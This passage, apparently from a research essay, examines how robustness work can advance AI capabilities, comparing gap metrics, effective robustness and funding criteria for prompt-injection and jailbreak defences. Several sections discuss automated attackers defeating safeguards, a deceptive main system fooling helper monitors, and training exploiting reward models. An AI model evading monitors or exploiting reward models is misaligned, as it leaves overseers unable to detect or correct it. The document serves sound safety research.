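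In a 2026 forum debate about these proposals, a critic argued that the same weaknesses hold back both alignment and capabilities research. Current models reason poorly about unclear questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing these problems would probably help with both alignment and designing new training methods. The critic gave the example of asking models to "think step by step", which began as a simple way to get more careful answers and helped lead to reasoning models. Greater skill would not solve the problem of trust either, because a model that is excellent at alignment research may still mislead the people who rely on it.

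A defender replied that training a model on a narrow skill usually doesn't improve its other skills much. Teaching a model Ainu, a language with few living speakers, could make it much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it better at debating ethics in general. Similarly, training on philosophical questions might help with philosophy more than with engineering. Companies already spend enormous sums on making models better at AI research, so a small group is unlikely to add much there, but it could greatly improve skills that companies neglect.

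The critic found it odd to assume that companies have already made all the easy gains if the research is easy and its results overlap with general capability. The defender answered that the overlap is small. To help settle this, researchers could train a model on conceptual questions and test it on both philosophy and AI research. But testing one model wouldn't show whether other people could reuse the training method for different skills.

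The defender was more worried about skills that companies aren't trying to develop but that could help AI escape human control, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to contain it. This concern applies to robustness research, which trains models to find weaknesses in other models. An automated attacker could become much better at defeating safeguards without improving at science or ordinary coding, so an average of general capability tests would not reveal the danger. A rule against general capabilities externalities would not rule out this kind of improvement, although Christiano's approach could count it as a downside.

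### AI systems that help with research

Christiano made his estimate in 2023, when people did almost all AI research. AI systems now help with more of it. The defender in the 2026 debate considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 much more helpful for experimental alignment work than Opus 4.1. Such help could speed up the whole field.

Safety researchers' side effects on capabilities don't necessarily do more harm when AI progress is faster. Suppose a defence accidentally advances capabilities by as much as the field used to achieve in a week. If the field now moves twice as fast, the defence brings powerful AI forward by three and a half days instead of a week. If AI has also doubled the speed of safety research, researchers lose as much safety work as they used to do in a week, so the harm is the same as before. If safety research hasn't sped up, they lose less work and the harm is smaller.

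This calculation treats the defence as a one-time gain. If the defence also made AI better at AI research, each gain could speed up the next, as in the model of faster-than-exponential growth. Side effects on research ability therefore deserve more attention than they did in 2023, even if side effects on ordinary tasks matter no more than before. Christiano's count of people is also becoming a less reliable guide, because a small safety team with many AI agents could do far more research, and have far larger side effects, than its share of the workforce suggests.

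It isn't clear whether AI will speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. If AI helps most with well-specified tasks, robustness research may benefit more than other areas of safety. A program can run thousands of attacks and count how many succeed, but people still have to judge arguments about how to align a much more capable system.

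## What does closing the gap between average-case and worst-case performance mean?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean urged researchers to narrow the gap between average-case and worst-case performance, but they gave no formula for it. The choice of formula matters because reasonable formulas can give different answers about which of two models has the narrower gap. A model can also have a narrow gap under all of them because it performs poorly even in the average case.

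### Three measures that disagree

Write a for a model's ordinary accuracy and r for its accuracy under attack. The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points:

a − r

This is the number of extra failures an attacker causes per 100 tasks. Another measure is the share of the model's ordinary successes that it loses under attack:

(a − r) / a

The log-odds gap compares odds instead of percentages:

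ln( a / (1 − a) ) − ln( r / (1 − r) )

A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. If an attack lowers its accuracy to 40%, the odds fall to 2 to 3, one sixth of what they were, so the log-odds gap is ln 6, or 1.79. Log-odds are most useful when accuracy is near 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 99% and a fall from 60% to 59.1% are both 0.9 points, but the first makes failures ten times as common. The log-odds gap is 2.31 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

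This example uses four hypothetical models. A is the starting point, and B is more capable than A but has no new defence. C is A with a defence that lowers its ordinary accuracy by two points. D is much worse than A at ordinary work and no better under attack.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Difference | Share lost | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 50% | 1.79 |
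| B | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 44% | 2.20 |
| C | 78% | 60% | 18 points | 23% | 0.86 |
| D | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 20% | 0.41 |

Going from A to B leaves the gap unchanged in points, narrows it as a share of successes and widens it in log-odds. All three results are correct. The attacker causes 40 extra failures for both A and B, but these are a smaller share of B's successes because B has more of them. The attack also divides B's odds of success by nine but A's by only six. A developer who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore report that the gap stayed the same, narrowed or widened.

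On every measure, C has a narrower gap than A, as it should, but unfortunately D has the narrowest gap of all. An extreme case is a spam filter that labels every email as spam. If half of all emails are spam, it is right 50% of the time whether or not anyone attacks it, so its gap is zero even though it is useless. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines resistance to attack separately from stability, which is how little a model's output changes when its input does. The filter is perfectly stable because it gives every email the same label.

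Real tests have the same problem. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models tasks in which some information, such as part of the user's request or a tool's description, was missing, irrelevant or wrong. Nobody chose these faults to defeat a particular model, so this was not a test of adversarial robustness, but the gap is calculated the same way. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on a harder set of software tasks. The loss on the professional tasks was larger in points (15.3 against 6.6) and in log-odds (0.66 against 0.39), but smaller as a share of the original score (21.8% against 26.4%).

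Xu and colleagues prefer the share lost, because a model with a low score has few points to lose. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same measure, the share of ordinary accuracy that an agent keeps, to make its robustness score independent of capability. Dividing by ordinary accuracy helps, but it doesn't get rid of D. On the professional tasks, Kimi-K3 lost the smallest share, falling from 40.0 to 39.0, but it also had the lowest ordinary score of the ten models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.6 even with the faults. With only 25 tasks, one more ordinary success would have raised Kimi-K3's loss from 2.5% to about 11%.

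### What a sound target needs

If two models have the same ordinary accuracy, the three measures always agree about which has the narrower gap, because each shrinks as accuracy under attack rises. For example, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the ordinary professional tasks. With the faults, Hunyuan scored 54.1 and Qwen 36.4, so Hunyuan has the narrower gap on all three measures. Holding ordinary performance fixed also rules out D and the filter that calls everything spam.

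When ordinary performance is fixed, narrowing the gap is the same as raising worst-case performance. Gleave and McLean's preference for narrowing the gap therefore matters only when a method also changes ordinary performance, because only then can the two measures give different results.

The gap also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Gleave and McLean cite two results for DensePure, the defence with about 84% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its guaranteed accuracy against very slight changes is 77.8%, a gap of at most 6 points. Against changes three times as large, which are still invisible to people, its guaranteed accuracy is 54.6%, a gap of at most 29 points.

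Accuracy under attack also depends on the kind of change the attacker can make. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluates ten classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of image models under attack. The usual test limits how much the attacker can change any single pixel value. Accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower than in that test when the attacker could choose the most damaging of several kinds of limit, including one on the total change to the image.

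For language models, testers have to state the attack method and the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on one version of Tulu 3. Ready-made templates succeeded half the time, GCG succeeded 31% of the time within ten steps, and an attack in which another model writes the prompts succeeded 42% of the time. The best estimate of the worst case is the highest of the three success rates. Similarly, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* defines robustness as 1 minus the highest risk over a stated set of attacks.

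Finally, the attacker has to adapt to the defence. If the attack is weak, the measured accuracy, m, is higher than the true worst case, r, and

measured gap = a − m = (a − r) − (m − r)

A defence can shrink the measured gap by making the model more robust, which reduces a − r, or by hiding its failures from one attack, which increases m − r. Gleave and McLean describe an example of such hiding, known as gradient masking, in image classifiers trained on slightly altered pictures. These classifiers resisted the usual attacks but were still easy to fool with pictures made to fool a different network. The usual attacks follow the slope of the loss, and the training had flattened that slope close to each picture without removing the errors further out.

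Suppose C's 60% came from an attack designed for A, and an attacker who has studied C's defence lowers it to 38%. C's gap is then 40 points, the same as A's, and C is slightly worse than A with or without an attack.

The target is to raise performance against a stated set of attacks by someone who knows the defence, while keeping ordinary performance within a range agreed beforehand. C meets this target if the range allows a two-point loss and the 60% holds up.

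### Comparing models of unequal ability

Average-case performance often changes by more than a couple of points, and researchers then need a way to account for the difference. They have been working on this since at least 2018, mostly for images that nobody has deliberately altered.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to know whether years of progress had made image classifiers more robust or just more accurate. They damaged ImageNet pictures in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For one type of damage, they defined relative corruption error as

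Σ ( Eₛ − E₀ ) / Σ ( Eₛ* − E₀* )

where Eₛ is the network's error rate at severity s, E₀ is its error rate on undamaged pictures, and the stars mark the same figures for AlexNet, an early network that serves as the reference. The numerator is the gap in points, added up over the five levels. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a later network, got 23.9% of undamaged pictures wrong, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. It also made fewer mistakes on damaged pictures, about 77% as many as AlexNet after adjusting for the difficulty of each type of damage. But its relative corruption error was 105%, meaning that damage lowered its accuracy slightly more than it lowered AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed.

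Relative corruption error has the same weakness as the difference in points, because it is that difference divided by a reference. With A as the reference, B would score 100%, C 45% and D 25%, so D would look best. A developer can also close the gap on this measure by building a bigger model. ResNeXt-50 had a relative corruption error of 88.6%, while the larger ResNeXt-101 had 80.1% without any method aimed at robustness. ResNeXt-101 was also more accurate on undamaged pictures.

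Effective robustness deals with this by asking how well a model of the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to do. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on new kinds of pictures, including fresh photographs and video frames. They plotted the models that had no special robustness training and fitted a line, using log-odds because the points then lay closer to a straight line. If β is the accuracy the line predicts on the new pictures for a model with ordinary accuracy a, then

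ln( β / (1 − β) ) = w × ln( a / (1 − a) ) + b

effective robustness = r − β

Here r is the model's actual accuracy on the new pictures, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. This is the same idea as differential progress in anomaly detection, except that the line is fitted to log-odds instead of percentages.

The method also applies to the four invented models if r is accuracy under attack. Suppose that A and B are typical undefended models, so the line passes through both, with slope ½ and intercept −ln 3. B's effective robustness is then zero, as it should be for a model that is only more capable. The line predicts 39% for C, which scores 60%, so C's effective robustness is 21 points. D scores 40% against a prediction of 25%, so its effective robustness is 15 points, but only because D does so badly on ordinary work that the line predicts a low score under attack.

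Taori and colleagues address this problem with a second requirement. They define relative robustness as the change in r from the original model, and they count a method as useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive. Compared with A, relative robustness is 10 points for B, 20 for C and zero for D, and only C meets both requirements.

Models like D exist. Taori and colleagues scored classifiers on the worst frame from each short stretch of video, which is close to a worst-case test. On one video dataset, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. Their relative robustness, calculated for ResNet-50 networks, averaged −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have done better even on the worst frames. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) applies both requirements to classifiers trained on few examples,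 and reports that methods often failed one or both.

Effective robustness is only as reliable as its baseline, which can be misleading when the test is a fixed set of hard pictures. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that less accurate models scored close to chance on it, while more accurate models gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet. A developer could therefore quickly close the gap between the two scores just by improving ordinary accuracy.

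The choice of ordinary test can reverse the result. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a large collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ordinary test came from YFCC. Each group did worse on the other group's ordinary pictures, which lowered the line's prediction for its results on new pictures and made those results look better by comparison. Shi and colleagues solved this by predicting from both ordinary tests at once. In a similar comparison between models trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, this cut the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one test from 3.9 points to 0.6.

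"Ordinary performance held fixed" must therefore mean performance on a broad set of tasks, as the transfer learning results of Salman and colleagues also suggest.

### Withstanding most changes instead of all

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) point out in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* that worst-case accuracy ignores how many of the slightly altered versions of a picture a model gets wrong. A model might correctly classify 99% of the altered versions of one picture and 1% of those of another, and worst-case accuracy would count both pictures as equally vulnerable.

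Probabilistic robustness, the relaxed target that Robey and colleagues proposed, is a compromise. The model fails on an input x with correct answer y only if

P( h(x + δ) ≠ y ) > t

where δ is now a random change and t is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Suppose a spam filter misreads 5 out of 1,000 random rewordings of an email. It passes with a tolerance of 1%, although it fails the worst-case test. With a tolerance of zero, the definition is practically the same as the worst case. Whoever uses it also has to say how to draw the random changes, since a rewording that is rare under one method may be common under another.

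Methods designed for probabilistic robustness are attractive because they reduce ordinary performance less. On CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of 1%, Robey and colleagues' training method beat the alternatives they tried by six percentage points. A later, larger comparison, *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (2025), was less favourable to such methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained 222 models on seven datasets, using more kinds of adversarial training than earlier studies had. Adversarial training usually gave better probabilistic robustness than the specialized methods, as well as better worst-case robustness. The specialized methods kept higher ordinary accuracy, which matters to someone trying to hold ordinary performance fixed.

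A tolerance gives less protection the more times an attacker can try. If 1% of random changes fool the model, even an attacker guessing at random has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and a more than 99% chance within 500. A tolerance therefore makes more sense in systems that cut users off after a few failures. Han and colleagues recommend using worst-case performance to assess security, and the share of harmless changes to understand and debug a model.

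### Objections to the gap as a target

The most obvious objection is that harm depends on how often a model fails under attack, not on the gap between its performance with and without attacks. A bank that expects attacks should prefer B, which fails on 50 of 100 attacked tasks, to A, which fails on 60, even though their gaps are equal in points. Taori and colleagues give a similar example. One model scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on new ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. They call the first model more robust, but a customer who cares only about new pictures should buy the second.

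This is right about choosing a model to deploy, which should depend on the model's absolute failure rate. The gap is useful for judging whether a method is progress on safety, which requires comparing the method's results with what greater capability would have achieved without it. B's improvement came from greater capability alone. B may not even reduce harm. If the bank trusts A with 100 tasks that attackers can reach and B with 150, A fails 60 times and B fails 75 times.

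The gap also matters in itself, because people usually decide how much to entrust to a model by watching it do ordinary work. The gap is how far the model's performance under attack falls short of what that work led them to expect.

Another objection is that most failures don't matter much. Gleave and McLean raise it themselves, with the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination and takes away 10 for a crash. By mistake, it also gives 3 points for circling the block whenever somebody has put certain stickers on the road signs. An attacker with stickers can make the car go round in circles, which is annoying but not deadly. A measure that only counts failures would count this the same as a crash. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most of an agent's failures are typically benign and a few are catastrophic.

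Rabanser and colleagues accordingly leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average. They score safety separately, as

1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

and they treat any drop in their safety measures as breaking a hard constraint. The separate score doesn't solve everything, because its severity weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, which is far too little if the worst one is a catastrophe.

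A better reply is to change what counts as a failure. The loss function in the worst-case formula can be 1 for a catastrophic outcome and 0 for everything else. Suppose an agent never sends a customer's savings to a stranger in ordinary use, but does so in 3% of attacked tasks. The gap is then 3 percentage points, which is also the absolute rate of catastrophe under attack. For failures that rarely happen without an attack, narrowing the gap is the same as reducing harm, which answers much of the objection about absolute harm. Ordinary usefulness still has to stay fixed, because an agent that refuses every task would also never send savings to a stranger.

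Catastrophic outcomes are hard to test for because someone has to list them beforehand, and they may be too rare to show up. If an attack causes a catastrophe in one of every 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. Testers need an attacker who searches specifically for catastrophes, rather than for whatever failures are easiest to cause.

The remaining objection is Christiano's commercial one, and holding ordinary performance fixed does not answer it. Taori and colleagues call lack of robustness one of the main obstacles to using machine learning in the real world, and their chief example is medical diagnosis.

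How valuable a narrower gap is depends on how often attacks happen and how much they cost. Suppose a developer can turn A into either B or C for the same price, a share q of customers' tasks come under attack, and a failure under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one. B has 12 fewer ordinary failures per 100 tasks, and C has 10 fewer failures per 100 attacked tasks. C is the better product when q is greater than

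12 / (12 + 10k)

If all failures cost the same, customers should prefer C only when more than 55% of tasks come under attack. If a failure under attack costs ten times as much, the threshold is 11%, and if it costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 1.2%. For most chatbots and writing tools, B would therefore sell better, and a company guided by its customers would build it and not try to close the gap. For an agent with access to bank accounts, C could easily be worth more. Robustness research has the most commercial value in markets like that, but companies in those markets also have the strongest reason to pay for the research themselves.

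## How can robustness work be chosen, tested and described to limit the externality?

Suppose a bank wants its customers' AI agents to pay bills that arrive by email, without obeying instructions a criminal has hidden in them. The bank could train the model to ignore such instructions. It could leave the model unchanged and have a separate classifier check each payment. Or it could let the agent pay only accounts the customer has already approved, up to a daily limit, so that the customer can't lose much even if the model is completely fooled.

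Robustness measures differ in how likely they are to advance general capabilities. Training changes the main model, and other people may use the same method to improve theirs, as happened with adversarial training. A separate classifier leaves the main model's abilities unchanged, although a more efficient way to train classifiers could be useful elsewhere. Limiting the payments an agent can make doesn't help anyone learn to build a stronger model. All of these measures might increase sales of agents, so developers can't avoid the commercial side effect just by leaving the model unchanged.

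### When system design can replace a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, advise most companies to look at the design of the whole system first. They start by asking when a robust model is worth its cost. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes no more errors under attack than it does otherwise. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only when

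p × A > z

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and one input in 100 is an attack, a robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth using. A bigger loss of accuracy may be acceptable if successful attacks cost more than ordinary errors. The robust model is then better when

cost of a successful attack / cost of an ordinary error > (1 − p) z / (p (A − z))

If a robust model loses three points of accuracy, the ratio has to be above 3.2 when one input in 100 is an attack, and above about 33 when one in 1,000 is. Both assumptions favour the robust model, and the calculation leaves out the extra cost of training it.

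Raff and colleagues therefore suggest ways to reduce p, many of which need no machine learning. A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone uses the model. It can add hand-written rules that an attacker would also have to get past, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions to estimate how common attacks are. If they check 300 and find no attacks, the true rate is probably below 1%.

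Raff and colleagues give the example of a Chinese government tax office that used facial recognition to validate invoices. Criminals got past it with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and fraudulently obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key, so that the office no longer depends on facial recognition.

In a 2025 paper, Raff and colleagues wrote that most applications might have no immediate need for robust models, though they expected attacks on models to become more common as companies fixed their easier weaknesses. They saw few alternatives to a robust model for Cylance, an antivirus product that anyone could install at home and study. Security researchers had worked out which strings of text would make it accept malicious files. Raff and colleagues also recommended robust models for governments, banks, and companies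 whose models other businesses build on, and called for benchmarks with more realistic attackers.

Their argument is weaker for agents and open-weight models. Asking users for a credit card doesn't keep out prompt injections, because the attacker only has to send the user an email. Raff and colleagues also thought most attackers couldn't practically get full knowledge of a model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. Spending limits can still protect an agent's user, but someone who runs their own copy of a model can remove the developer's limits.

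### Fault-tolerant alignment

A sign-up barrier can't protect a reward model either, because the training process that uses the reward model is what exploits it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean proposed fault-tolerant alignment, the search for alignment methods that still work when some of the helper models have flaws. They compare it to giving a program only the permissions it needs, which limits the damage if someone finds a bug in it.

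One suggestion is to keep the main system and its helpers as separate as possible. If a helper only inspects the main system, the main system should not be able to query the helper. The two should interact only in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment), and developers should not use the results for training.

Gleave and McLean also suggest using several different kinds of helper, so that one may detect the deception even if the main system fools the others. Suppose each of three helpers misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But if half of the deceptions that fool the first helper also fool the other two, all three miss it at least 10% of the time. Gleave and McLean acknowledge that attacks often transfer between models, and that a capable system could combine attacks on several helpers.

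Developers can't fully isolate a helper that provides the training signal, such as a reward model, but they can limit how much the main system exploits it. One option is to start with a model that imitates people and limit how hard training pushes it towards higher scores. Another is to periodically return the main system to an earlier version. For example, if the main system learns that flattery earns high scores and people later correct the reward model, developers can go back to a version that hadn't yet learned this and continue training it with the corrected reward model. The reward model can then be exploited once, as long as the same exploit doesn't keep working. If the new run turns out very differently from the old one, the old one may have been exploiting a flaw.

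Fault-tolerant alignment still requires a small core of components that developers can trust, and going back to an earlier version doesn't help against a trick that nobody notices. The approach also protects training more than the finished system, which outsiders may still be able to fool.

Repeated resets could also create a capabilities externality by letting developers train a model for longer before its real quality falls, the same benefit they would get from a hardened reward model. Inspection tools whose results never feed back into training are less likely to have this effect.

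### Testing for differential progress

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with general capability, because they found intuition to be a poor guide to what a test measures. For example, two popular tests of how well chat models satisfy human preferences correlated with general capability at 78.7% and 62.1%. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test similar skills, correlate at 81.5%.

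The correlation is more informative together with the slope. If models' safety scores range only from 70.0 to 70.9 but follow the same order as their capability, the rank correlation is 100%, even though a much more capable model is barely safer. Ren and colleagues consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation and a steep slope.

Ren and colleagues want safety research to pursue goals that can be measured separately from general capability, which means designing benchmarks where greater capability doesn't automatically bring a better score. For prompt injection, testers could use only tasks that every model completes reliably when nobody attacks it, so that failures under attack are less likely to come from incompetence. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with general capability is not enough, since scoring models by tossing coins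 would give a correlation near zero and measure nothing.

Even a good benchmark doesn't show why a new model did better. If a company's larger model resists more attacks, the company should claim progress on safety only for the part of the improvement that greater capability doesn't explain, to avoid what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The simplest way to find how much of a robustness gain comes from a new method is to test the same model with and without it. But companies usually change a model's size, data and training all at once, and then compare the new model with the old one. Rankings that list only the best accuracy under attack also reward researchers for using bigger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 record, for instance, came largely from choosing a better combination of network size and training data.

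A benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI tests, holds each model constant while changing the prompts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the Resilience Gap.

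The average is misleading, because the gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models and so must have averaged close to zero for the five larger ones. Eight models are too few to tell whether capability brings robustness, as this pattern might suggest, and Maple and colleagues call the result tentative.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, so these attacks fell short of the worst case. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood the rewritten requests or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks. They advise reading the results alongside capability scores because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Testers could also rewrite harmless requests in the same way to find out whether a model is reacting to the harmful content or only to the rewriting.

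### X-risk sheets

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* includes a questionnaire, called an x-risk sheet, that researchers can fill in for their own papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Eight of the 15 questions are about how the work might make future AI safer, and six are about the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers who fill it in have to explain how their work improves safety more than capabilities, and name a way it could speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer.

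Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for the paper on adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues. They judged that the method improved the balance between safety and capabilities because it lowered ordinary accuracy and made training more expensive. They noted that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but saw little room for further gains. They also ticked a box for methods that companies under competitive pressure may not adopt because they trade off strongly against capability or economic value.

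Another of their examples shows that an externality can come from a project's tools. The Jiminy Cricket project built text games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers sped up text generation in a widely used software library, which could also help people working on capabilities. They thought the effect was small because other tools offered similar speed-ups. A comparison of safety and capability scores would not have shown it.

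At least two later papers include completed sheets. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the jailbreak tests used in *Safetywashing*, says that automated attacks could also find failures on ordinary tasks. This could make AI more reliable and give companies more economic reason to let it act autonomously. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests models for dangerous knowledge and studies how to remove it. It says in its sheet that removing knowledge doesn't improve general capabilities, but that the benchmark might guide people who want to cause harm.

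Hendrycks is an author of both papers, so they don't show that the practice has spread beyond the people who proposed it. In an early attempt to encourage others, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* announced $50,000 in awards for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI.

The sheets make researchers think about side effects they might otherwise ignore, including commercial ones. But researchers assess their own work and the questions don't require measurements, so someone already convinced that a project is harmless can complete the sheet without learning anything. The answers would be more useful if researchers also reported how their method affected results on general capability tests.

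### What funders ask for

Funders can raise these questions before a project begins. The US National Science Foundation ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. According to the forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the call for proposals excluded work that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better standard performance, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The call also required researchers to state safety guarantees precisely and support them with rigorous evidence. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme.

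The exclusion applies only to work that makes a model more robust by making it more capable. A project to harden reward models could therefore qualify even if it had a large capabilities externality, because the added safety would not come from better standard performance.

More recent funders have also asked for work related to worst-case behaviour. Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, including reward hacking of human oversight, where a model earns approval without doing what people want, and using a model's internals to estimate how often it will misbehave in rare cases. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences asks for evaluations with construct validity, meaning they measure what they are supposed to, and predictive validity, meaning their results predict what happens in practice. A robustness test that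 mostly measured general capability would lack construct validity.

A funder could ask applicants to name the general capability tests they will run and the largest improvement they expect on them, and it could pay for the tests as part of the grant. This wouldn't prevent an unexpected externality, but researchers would find it harder to leave out an inconvenient result.

### Reading a robustness claim

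OpenAI claims that adversarial training made GPT-6 Astra more robust. Prompt injections had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI states the number of attempts, which many such claims leave out, but readers need more information to tell how much of the improvement came from greater capability.

Most importantly, they need a result for a version of Astra that received only the robustness training that Sol had. Suppose attackers would have succeeded against this version 20% of the time. Greater capability and other changes would then account for 7 points of the 18.5-point improvement, and the new robustness training for 11.5. But Google's researchers suspected that greater capability had made Gemini easier to attack in some ways. If the same were true of Astra, attackers might have succeeded 35% of the time against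 the version without the new training. The training would then have cut the rate by 26.5 points, 8 more than the comparison with Sol suggests.

Training a second large model just for this comparison would be very expensive. If the robustness training comes late, a developer can instead save a copy of the model just before that training starts and test the copy. Otherwise, the developer could run the comparison on a smaller model, although the result might not hold for the large one.

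Readers also need to know whether the new training changed how well the model does ordinary work, such as following instructions in an email when its user wants it to. OpenAI would need to test both versions on such tasks and on general reasoning and coding benchmarks. If those scores rose too, the training had a capabilities externality.

Finally, the test reused a fixed set of attacks. New attacks by people who know about the defence would show whether the model had learned to resist prompt injection in general or only attacks like those it had already seen.

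A more informative announcement might say that new training cut the attack success rate on the same model from 20% to 8.5%, against attackers who knew about the training, while scores on ordinary tasks changed by at most one point. These figures are partly invented, but a claim like this would let readers separate progress on robustness from progress on capability.

### A checklist for robustness projects and claims

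1. Could a permission, a spending limit or a separate check prevent the harm without changing the main model?
2. Did the researchers compare the same model with and without the method, using equal computation?
3. Did the attackers know about the defence, and how many attempts did they have?
4. How did the method affect a broad range of ordinary tasks, including harmless requests that look suspicious?
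5. How closely does the safety score follow general capability across models, and how steeply does it rise?
6. Could other people use the method, or the tools built for it, to make models more capable?
7. Will the result lead a company to give its AI more access or autonomy, and how much harm could a successful attack then do?
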